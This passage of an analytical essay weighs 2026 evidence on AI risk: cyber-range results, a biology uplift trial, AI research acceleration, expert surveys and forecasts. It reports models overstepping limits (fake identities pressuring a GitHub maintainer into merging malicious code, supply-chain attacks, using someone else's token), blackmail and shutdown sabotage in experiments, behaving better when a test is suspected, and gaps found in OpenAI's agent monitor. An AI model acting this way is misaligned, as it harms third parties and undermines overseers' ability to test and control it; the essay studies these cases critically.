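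METR had also relied on limited capabilities in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). There are signs that this basis for judging the risk low is weakening. In November, METR examined another part of the August document, on the danger of AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

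Outsiders can check little of this. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the blacked-out passages in a separate METR study of Anthropic's research, Pip White (2026), who heads the company in Britain and Ireland, declined to supply them because they were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that leaving them out "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Her reason is fair if faster progress is dangerous, but it is also a reason to let a government body with a duty of secrecy read the material withheld from the public.

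### What the same evidence would permit

METR's October verdict would lead to opposite results under different rules. If Anthropic had to show that its models were safe in Yampolskiy's sense, it would have failed and could not have released them. Under the state laws, it could release them as long as it published its framework and reported incidents.

It could also go ahead under the federal bill that Anthropic drafted. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model found to pose an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. No official could have shown that with a review in which the best guess was that the risk was low. Calvin thinks the draft sets an enormously high bar for blocking a model. A regulator would have to show imminent danger from evidence held mostly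 by the company, and METR doubts that the company's own methods would reveal such a danger.

Anthropic once voluntarily accepted a version of the developer's burden. Calvin complains that its latest safety policy no longer commits it to slow down or stop, regardless of what competitors do, if it can't give enough assurance about the risk. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defends this change too as a matter of flexibility. A company understandably wouldn't want to carry that burden alone, since it would lose ground to competitors who had promised nothing, but that is an argument for putting the burden on all of them by law.

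Such a law could require less than proof. Because METR's reassurance depended on what the models couldn't do, a legislature could require developers to say in advance which test results would end that reassurance. If a model produced those results, its developer could not release it or use it internally until an independent reviewer was persuaded that the safeguards or training were good enough. Developers would carry a heavier burden only for models that might be able to cause a catastrophe, and regulators could act before one happened. The rule would still depend on tests that detect dangerous abilities in time, even when a model has some reason to hide them.

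## What measurements of AI systems say about urgency

A law that makes developers act on test results needs tests that measure the right things. Researchers published many measurements of AI systems in 2026, and people on both sides of the dispute cite them. Those who call the danger urgent usually claim that dangerous abilities exist or are near, that progress leaves little time, and that methods for controlling AI systems are not ready. The argument for urgency about misalignment depends on all three claims. Rapid progress would be less worrying if developers could already control whatever they built, and they would have more time to develop control methods if dangerous systems were decades away.

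### Breaking into a simulated company

The best recent evidence that AI has a dangerous ability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 that has studied more than 30 advanced systems. AISI runs some of its tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practicing attacks. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step attack on The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

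AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier ranges had a weak path for the model to find. Zero Energy had none, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the network without human help in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

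| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. It might still fail in future runs, but if its true success rate were below about 78 percent, the chance of twelve straight successes would have been less than one in twenty. The models also ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected models to take much longer to complete the range.

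Several conditions limit what the result shows about real attacks. AISI switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from doing such work for the public. Nobody was defending the network, and a typical attack by the faster model took more than 15 hours, which might give a company's security staff time to notice. A mistake in setting up the range also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, so their record might not have been perfect without the mistake.

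The lack of safeguards is perhaps the least reassuring of these conditions. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, and AISI found that in 2025 open models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones. The gap had narrowed by February 2026, though AISI warns that open models may not match the jumps closed models have made since. If they do match them, the safeguards on OpenAI's models will have delayed misuse by only months.

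AISI has nothing to sell, though an institute that studies AI's dangers has some interest in finding them. It also had a reason to hope for the opposite result here, because the models beat its hardest test the first time AISI used it. OpenAI's interest is more obvious, since it says both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber ability, and a company may enjoy announcing that its product is so powerful. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. AISI's results support the rating, so the rating is more than advertising.

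Another set of tests had less dramatic results. Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, had GPT-6 Astra look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 63 percent on easy challenges, compared with 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 percent on hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. Both did slightly better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. Irregular earns money from such testing and has some interest in results that make it look necessary, but the failures on the Elite challenges do not serve that interest.

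Together the tests show that AI can now carry out, for a few hundred dollars, a kind of computer break-in that normally takes skilled people. That is enough to justify spending on security now. The tests do not show that AI can cause mass death, which would take further steps, such as using access to a power company's network to keep the power off for weeks.

### What novices managed in a laboratory

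In biology, the most direct experiment points the other way. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly chose about half the participants to have access to AI chatbots as well as the internet, and gave the rest access only to the internet, so a difference between the groups would probably be due to the AI.

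Four of the people with AI (about 5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6 percent). These numbers are too small for the trial to have detected a moderate benefit on this measure. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 percent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

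The main result suits AI companies, but Hong and colleagues registered the comparison in advance, so they could not easily have chosen a flattering one afterward. The trial is good evidence that a model can do well on biology exams without making a novice competent at lab work, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026, because it ran in the summer of 2025 and the models in it are now about a year and a half old. In hacking, OpenAI's models went from complete failure on Zero Energy to complete success in one generation. Models may improve more slowly at helping with laboratory work, because a chatbot can't handle the equipment itself, but this trial can't show how much more slowly. Anthropic has since told investors that its most capable models could give meaningful help to people trying to make biological weapons. Repeating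 the trial with current models would do more to settle the question than another exam.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

How urgent the concern is depends partly on whether AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October, had staff inside the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

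Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR's staff guess that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and they are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

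METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, but it depends on companies for access and acknowledges that criticizing redactions could reduce that access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic had a clearer interest, because investors like to hear that a business is speeding up, and METR published the assessment two weeks before the company's shares began trading. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and a company that only wanted to advertise its progress would have had reason to redact less.

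Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks it is the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. A model's abilities depend on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the developer's methods use that power. If each normally supplies half of the progress, and computing power grows no faster than before, the methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double, because half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2. If methods normally supply two-thirds of the progress, they need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for methods improving anywhere from 2 to 3 times as fast.

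Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the simple model Cotra uses, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of research labor multiplied by the square root of computing power for experiments. With the same computing power, tripling the rate therefore takes nine times the labor, and doubling it takes four times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so she raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, though people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

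The calculation squares one of its inputs, so small changes in that input can change the result a lot. If we start from METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers instead of 2, and again give methods half the credit for normal progress, methods must improve 1.8 times as fast, which takes only about three times the labor. Cotra says her estimate is very uncertain, and it is best treated as an illustration. But it shows why a doubling would be alarming, because AI that already multiplies researchers' work several times over might soon multiply it much further.

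The doubling may have a more ordinary cause. Around 2024, developers learned to train models to reason at length before answering. A pseudonymous writer argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models then began to improve about twice as fast, and that Anthropic's had a similar one-time speedup in late 2025. Nobody credited OpenAI's acceleration to AI helping with research, because the agents of the time weren't good enough, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's shouldn't be the same improvement arriving later. Epoch AI gives this some support with an analysis that found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, and that separate trends for reasoning models and older ones fitted the data best.

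METR's staff have seen evidence they can't publish that counts against this explanation, or at least led them to credit AI. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart using public evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's graph rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast also fits quite well.

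The two explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. If better training caused the acceleration, Anthropic's progress should continue at roughly its new pace. If AI is improving the research that improves AI, the pace should keep increasing. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent such an increase over the next year. Anthropic appears to expect one. Its safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company meets if it observes or expects AI to double its earlier pace of progress. According to Cotra, the company told investors early in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended share filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from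 current ones.

### A sudden fall in prediction errors

OpenAI has published a measurement that looks even more dramatic. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, so a model that gives a high probability to what actually comes next has a low loss. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on samples of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

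*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, a model's effective number of choices for the next piece of code used to shrink by about 2 percent a year and is now shrinking at a rate of about 14 percent a year.

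OpenAI chose what to release and has an interest in looking as if it is pulling ahead, but outsiders can analyze the figures it published. The doubt is mainly about what caused the break. Another pseudonymous writer, gw, points out in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger base models. In about March 2026 it finished one, code-named Spud, which its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A backlog of ordinary human research could produce a sharp drop if it all arrived together. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but thinks analysts should have to rule it out before attributing the break to AI. That seems right, though the same backlog couldn't produce a second drop.

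A seven times faster fall in loss also doesn't mean that models become useful or dangerous seven times faster. Loss describes a model before the later training that teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but says it has drawbacks as a basis for limits on development. His position gives him a stake in which limits the industry adopts. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indexes of ability show no matching break. On December 5, METR's researchers hypothesized that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use a longer answer. For now, the loss data are a reason to watch OpenAI's next few models closely, but they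 are weak evidence about how much time is left.

### Work that models still do badly

AI isn't reliable at the tasks that make up AI research, though one might expect it to be if it were about to take over that research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their success rate was 79 percent at monitoring training runs, but 25 percent at writing the code that delivers models to users.

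These figures describe an assistant whose work people have to check. But the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent, and an assistant that often fails can still save a lot of time if its failures are easy to spot. If three attempts at a task each had an independent 46 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed 84 percent of the time. In practice, an agent that fails once is more likely to fail again for the same reason, so the gain from retrying is smaller. The gain disappears if checking an answer takes as long as producing one, as it may for a new research idea.

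OpenAI sells its agents and so has reason to make them look capable, which makes the failures it reports fairly credible. In an earlier report with the same title, from September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It added that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as measures such as the amount of code its researchers write, and that people still decide which ideas to pursue.

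Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a stricter standard in November. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. But two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analyzing a data center.

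People may tend to mark a machine down when they grade it on their own jobs, and the tasks came from a single organization. Still, the result reveals a weakness in METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, which relied on a version of Epoch's index of abilities. Fable and Astra score about the same on Epoch's index but were 17 points apart on real work. METR's estimate may therefore be right about well-specified tasks but a poor guide to the rest of research, as METR itself warns.

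METR has faced a similar complaint about its best-known graph, which estimates the length of the software tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. The objection weakens claims such as "this model can do a day's work" more than it weakens the finding that newer models do much better than older ones on the same tasks.

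These results don't contradict the claim that AI is speeding up research, because a tool can do that long before it can replace anyone. The failures at Epoch are better evidence against the claim that AI can already run a laboratory without people. These tests can't predict how soon it might do so.

### Whether developers can keep systems under control

METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because of the models' limited abilities, so as models become more capable, safety will depend more on whether developers can control them. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 is discouraging on this point, because it found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, has campaigned on AI's dangers, but more than 100 experts helped write it, and more than 30 countries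 nominated members of its advisory panel, including some whose governments are eager to attract AI companies.

Recent incidents suggest that current controls have gaps. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents, and found some. OpenAI says it has since patched those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. OpenAI's own infrastructure was also breached on July 19, during an evaluation of hacking ability, according to a company report that dprkay links to.

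Bot Mutiny also reports an incident that Anthropic disclosed. During a test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real programmer, who maintained a project on the software-sharing site GitHub, into approving malicious code. AISI says it has found no evidence of harm. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding reports that GPT-6 Astra attempted similar attacks. OpenAI had described the model as better than its predecessor at respecting the limits of a task. Gooding wrote for Socket, which sells protection against such attacks and has an interest in alarming readers about them. Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in playing down incidents that suggest they can't control what they sell, so their own disclosures are more credible.

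System cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model, sometimes also record misbehavior in ordinary use. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case in which the model needed to log in to GitHub for a task, found a password-like token that it knew belonged to someone else, and used it without asking. The model was trying to finish its user's task, not gain power, but it ignored a limit that any employee would have understood. Bengio expects roughly this behavior from a system when its goal conflicts with a safety rule.

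### The objection that tests prompt what they find

More alarming behavior usually comes from experiments designed to provoke it. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, from June 2025, Lynch and colleagues had models manage the email of a fictional company. Each model learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect themselves, and they said they knew of no such case in real use.

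Critics think such experiments reveal more about the script than about the model. A language model learns from many stories, and when given one about a doomed machine and a guilty executive, it may just continue it in the obvious way. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, also from 2025, Summerfield and colleagues compare this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those researchers wanted to find language and relied heavily on striking anecdotes, and stricter tests failed to confirm much of what they reported. Several of the critics worked at AISI, which studies AI's dangers, so they had little to gain from saying that colleagues exaggerate those dangers.

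A dispute from 2025 shows how the objection can be right. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI risk, gave OpenAI's model o3 a series of mathematics problems and told it that the computer would shut down before it finished. o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 when Palisade added an instruction to allow it. Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, suspected that the instructions left it unclear whether o3 should finish the problems or accept the shutdown. They told it explicitly that the shutdown took priority, and the resistance disappeared. Both work for an AI developer, but o3 is a competitor's model. A system that sabotages a shutdown because its instructions conflict could still be dangerous, since people often give conflicting instructions. But this problem is different from a drive for self-preservation, and probably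 easier to fix.

Artificial tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the blackmail scenario was a test. It blackmailed in 55 percent of runs when it concluded the scenario was real, compared with 6.5 percent when it concluded it was a test. The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so some other difference between the runs may explain part of the gap.

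OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, examined this more directly in September 2025. They trained o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. After the training, it took hidden, forbidden actions in 0.4 percent of test runs, down from 13 percent. OpenAI would benefit from showing that such training works, but the researchers also reported that the model often recognized it was being tested. It misbehaved less when they altered its written reasoning to make it more aware of the test, and more when they made it less aware. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognizing that it was being tested.

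So the rates from these experiments can't be used to estimate how often a model would do the same thing in ordinary use. A contrived scenario can raise them, and a model that suspects a test can lower them, by unknown amounts. The claim that control isn't ready is stronger without them. It requires only the evidence that models have recently broken limits their developers set, including limits that protected real people and companies, and that outside reviewers can't yet tell a well-behaved model from one that recognizes a test. That evidence doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable or that the models have any lasting aim of their own.

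### Systems that do not exist yet

All these measurements concern models that people can still switch off, while people who fear extinction mostly worry about systems that could stop us from switching them off. A bank that watches a new cashier handle small sums learns something about him, but not what he would do with sole charge of the vault. Similarly, no one can test how a model would behave with a real chance of taking power unless it has that chance, and running the test then would be reckless.

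Scientists often use simplified mathematical models to study dangers they can't reproduce. In *Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?* (2024), Kovařík, van Merwijk and Mattsson ask whether this approach would work for the risk of human extinction from AI. They start from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it, as when a school rewarded for exam results teaches little else. Their extreme version of the law holds that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if a powerful enough system pursued it to the limit. They examine what a mathematical model would need to contain to evaluate this claim, without taking a position on whether it is true.

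A model in which AI can only move blocks around a grid, for example, can't show whether AI would kill people for their resources, because it contains no people who could die and no resources that they need. To test the argument, researchers would have to add both and let the AI affect people in ways its designers had not foreseen. Each addition makes the model harder to analyze, and a model that included them all might be nearly as hard to understand as the world itself. The three authors conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger even if it is real.

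This is a serious problem for critics such as Andreessen who demand a testable hypothesis and treat the lack of one as evidence of safety. If the methods couldn't detect the danger even if it existed, their failure to find it should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk. The lack of a test isn't evidence that AI will kill everyone either, and anyone could defend a groundless fear by saying that science can't detect the danger.

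The argument also covers less than its title suggests. It is about extinction through the extreme pursuit of a goal, and researchers can observe many of the steps toward smaller catastrophes. For each new model, they can measure whether it helps a novice grow a virus, how long it takes to enter a defended network, and whether a monitor catches it breaking a rule. They can't use these measurements to determine the probability that a system far more capable than any tested so far would turn against people and succeed.

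## How expert estimates and past warnings have held up

No test can yet measure the chance that a much more capable AI system would turn against people and succeed, so anyone who gives a number is relying on judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on such numbers. Expert judgment may still be some evidence about the danger, but how much depends on who answered the question, how researchers worded it, and how well earlier forecasts and warnings about AI turned out.

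### What AI researchers said in 2023

The 5 percent figure that Bengio cites comes from a survey by the research group AI Impacts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe how they contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. About 15 percent of them, or 2,778 researchers, took part in the fall of 2023. Grace and her colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions, chosen at random:

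| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The 10 percent median is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could lead to extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version of the question, and people tend to choose round numbers, so a small difference between the groups could move the median from 5 to 10 percent. A larger inconsistency is that respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave even odds that they would be able to do every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close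 together.

Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, gave estimates almost a million times lower. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway. The survey still gives a rough idea of how worried they were, but it is too imprecise for the difference between 5 percent and 10 percent to be meaningful.

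Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, while 58 percent put the chance of extremely bad ones at 5 percent or more. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in mid-2026 its website still listed the results as "coming soon", so the figures quoted in the current dispute are three years old.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

Critics of the survey suspect that people who worry about AI were more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that few people quit once they had started. Only about a tenth of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given it little or very little thought gave the same median of 5 percent. This is good evidence that campaigners did not create the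 result, though it can't show what the 85 percent of invited researchers who did not respond would have said.

Other selection effects could bias the estimate in either direction. When AI Impacts asked people in 2024 why they had declined to take part, two of the twelve who replied gave reasons that included disapproval of where such research leads. Losing such skeptics would make the estimate too high. But researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk, so losing them would make the overall estimate too low. Selection also begins before any survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that AI researchers may be unusually optimistic about their field, and someone who expects AI to kill everyone may well choose another career.

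Survey results can depend heavily on selection when the respondents are people who chose to attend an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event began, the audience gave a median answer between 40 and 60 percent to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Selection doesn't explain the whole gap between the audience's answer and the original survey's, because the wording differed slightly and AI had improved for more than two years in between.

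The most alarming figures come from individuals. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists several alongside Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if governments do not regulate AI and companies do not slow down together. Averaging these figures would be pointless because they depend on different conditions and reporters seldom seek out a researcher whose estimate is 0.1 percent.

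Roughly 1,560 published AI researchers in the survey gave at least a 5 percent chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction. Even if everyone who didn't respond thought the chance was zero, those researchers would still be about 8 percent of the people contacted. This refutes the claim that nobody who understands AI takes the danger seriously, but it doesn't show what a typical researcher thinks.

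### Whether people who know the arguments worry more

Some people who fear AI think their critics haven't read the arguments. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by asking AI experts how well they knew certain terms. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a large AI conference, and 111 responded. About 9 percent of the respondents worked on AI safety.

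Only 21 percent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The term refers to the third premise of the argument about misalignment, that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown are useful for many aims. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for only about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion.

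Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but his data don't establish this. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so concern may lead to familiarity rather than the reverse. The safety researchers were both more familiar with AI safety terms and more worried, so they alone could account for much of the correlation. Field also had participants read a short passage about AI, which in most cases argued for concern, and found no clear change in their views. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but one would expect it to change views somewhat if ignorance were the main obstacle.

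His respondents agreed on more than the public debate suggests. Seventy-seven percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent thought people generally overstate those risks. These views are compatible, and at least 20 percent of respondents must have held both.

### What a panel of forecasters said in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make predictions more accurate, has surveyed the same panel repeatedly since 2025. The panel's 339 experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel also includes superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) and members of the public.

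In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive would die within five years. That means more than 800 million deaths, far short of extinction. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

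| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

So two experts who agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be can still give estimates of the risk this century that differ fivefold, if they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Someone who thought these two scenarios were the only possible ones, and equally likely, would put the risk by 2100 at 6 percent.

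Experts were more pessimistic than the public about smaller disasters. They gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage, while the public gave 35 percent. This doesn't fit the idea that hype has made the public fear dangers that experts dismiss.

Such figures also need careful reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction after readers noticed that it had misreported one question. Experts had predicted what other panelists would conclude, but the institute had presented their answers as the probability of the event itself.

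### Eight weeks of argument

In an earlier study, the institute tested whether disagreement about AI would shrink if people discussed it properly. Over eight weeks in the spring of 2023, 11 skeptics and 11 worried participants debated the subject (Rosenberg 2025, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*). The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The worried participants were experts recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so neither group is representative of a profession.

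The median skeptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, while the median worried participant's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. Most of that small movement had little to do with the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

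The study defined existential catastrophe very narrowly, as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the population stayed below a million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year. If AI took permanent control but kept a few million people in comfort and the economy running, that would not count. It would count under AI Impacts' wording, so AI Impacts' 5 percent and the skeptics' 0.12 percent are estimates of different things.

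The two groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The skeptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps, while the worried group started from the example of the large mammals that died out on most continents after people arrived.

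The two groups were much closer on whether AI would do severe harm over the next thousand years, such as a collapse in population or extremely low well-being. The skeptics put the chance at 30 percent and the worried group at 40 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing and about extinction itself. The skeptics still took the risk seriously, and one of them said that a 1 percent risk was high.

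Participants also looked for evidence that would settle the matter by 2030. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would discover that AI systems could operate on their own, including by resisting shutdown outside a laboratory. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. If they were right, even an unusually informative result by then will leave most of the disagreement in place.

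### Forecasts of AI progress checked against results

Forecasts about AI's abilities are easier to check. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict the best scores AI would achieve by June 2022. On a test of competition mathematics, they expected 12.7 percent, but the result was 50.3 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from 2021 did much better, and Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical side eerily accurate.

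In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts on various dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions with what happened. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to AI's actual results:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
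| Score on a broad multiple-choice exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. But they overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would become and how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, so they weren't simply too cautious about technology. If the four AI results were independent, they would favor the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, but a better model tends to do better on all four, so the real advantage is much smaller.

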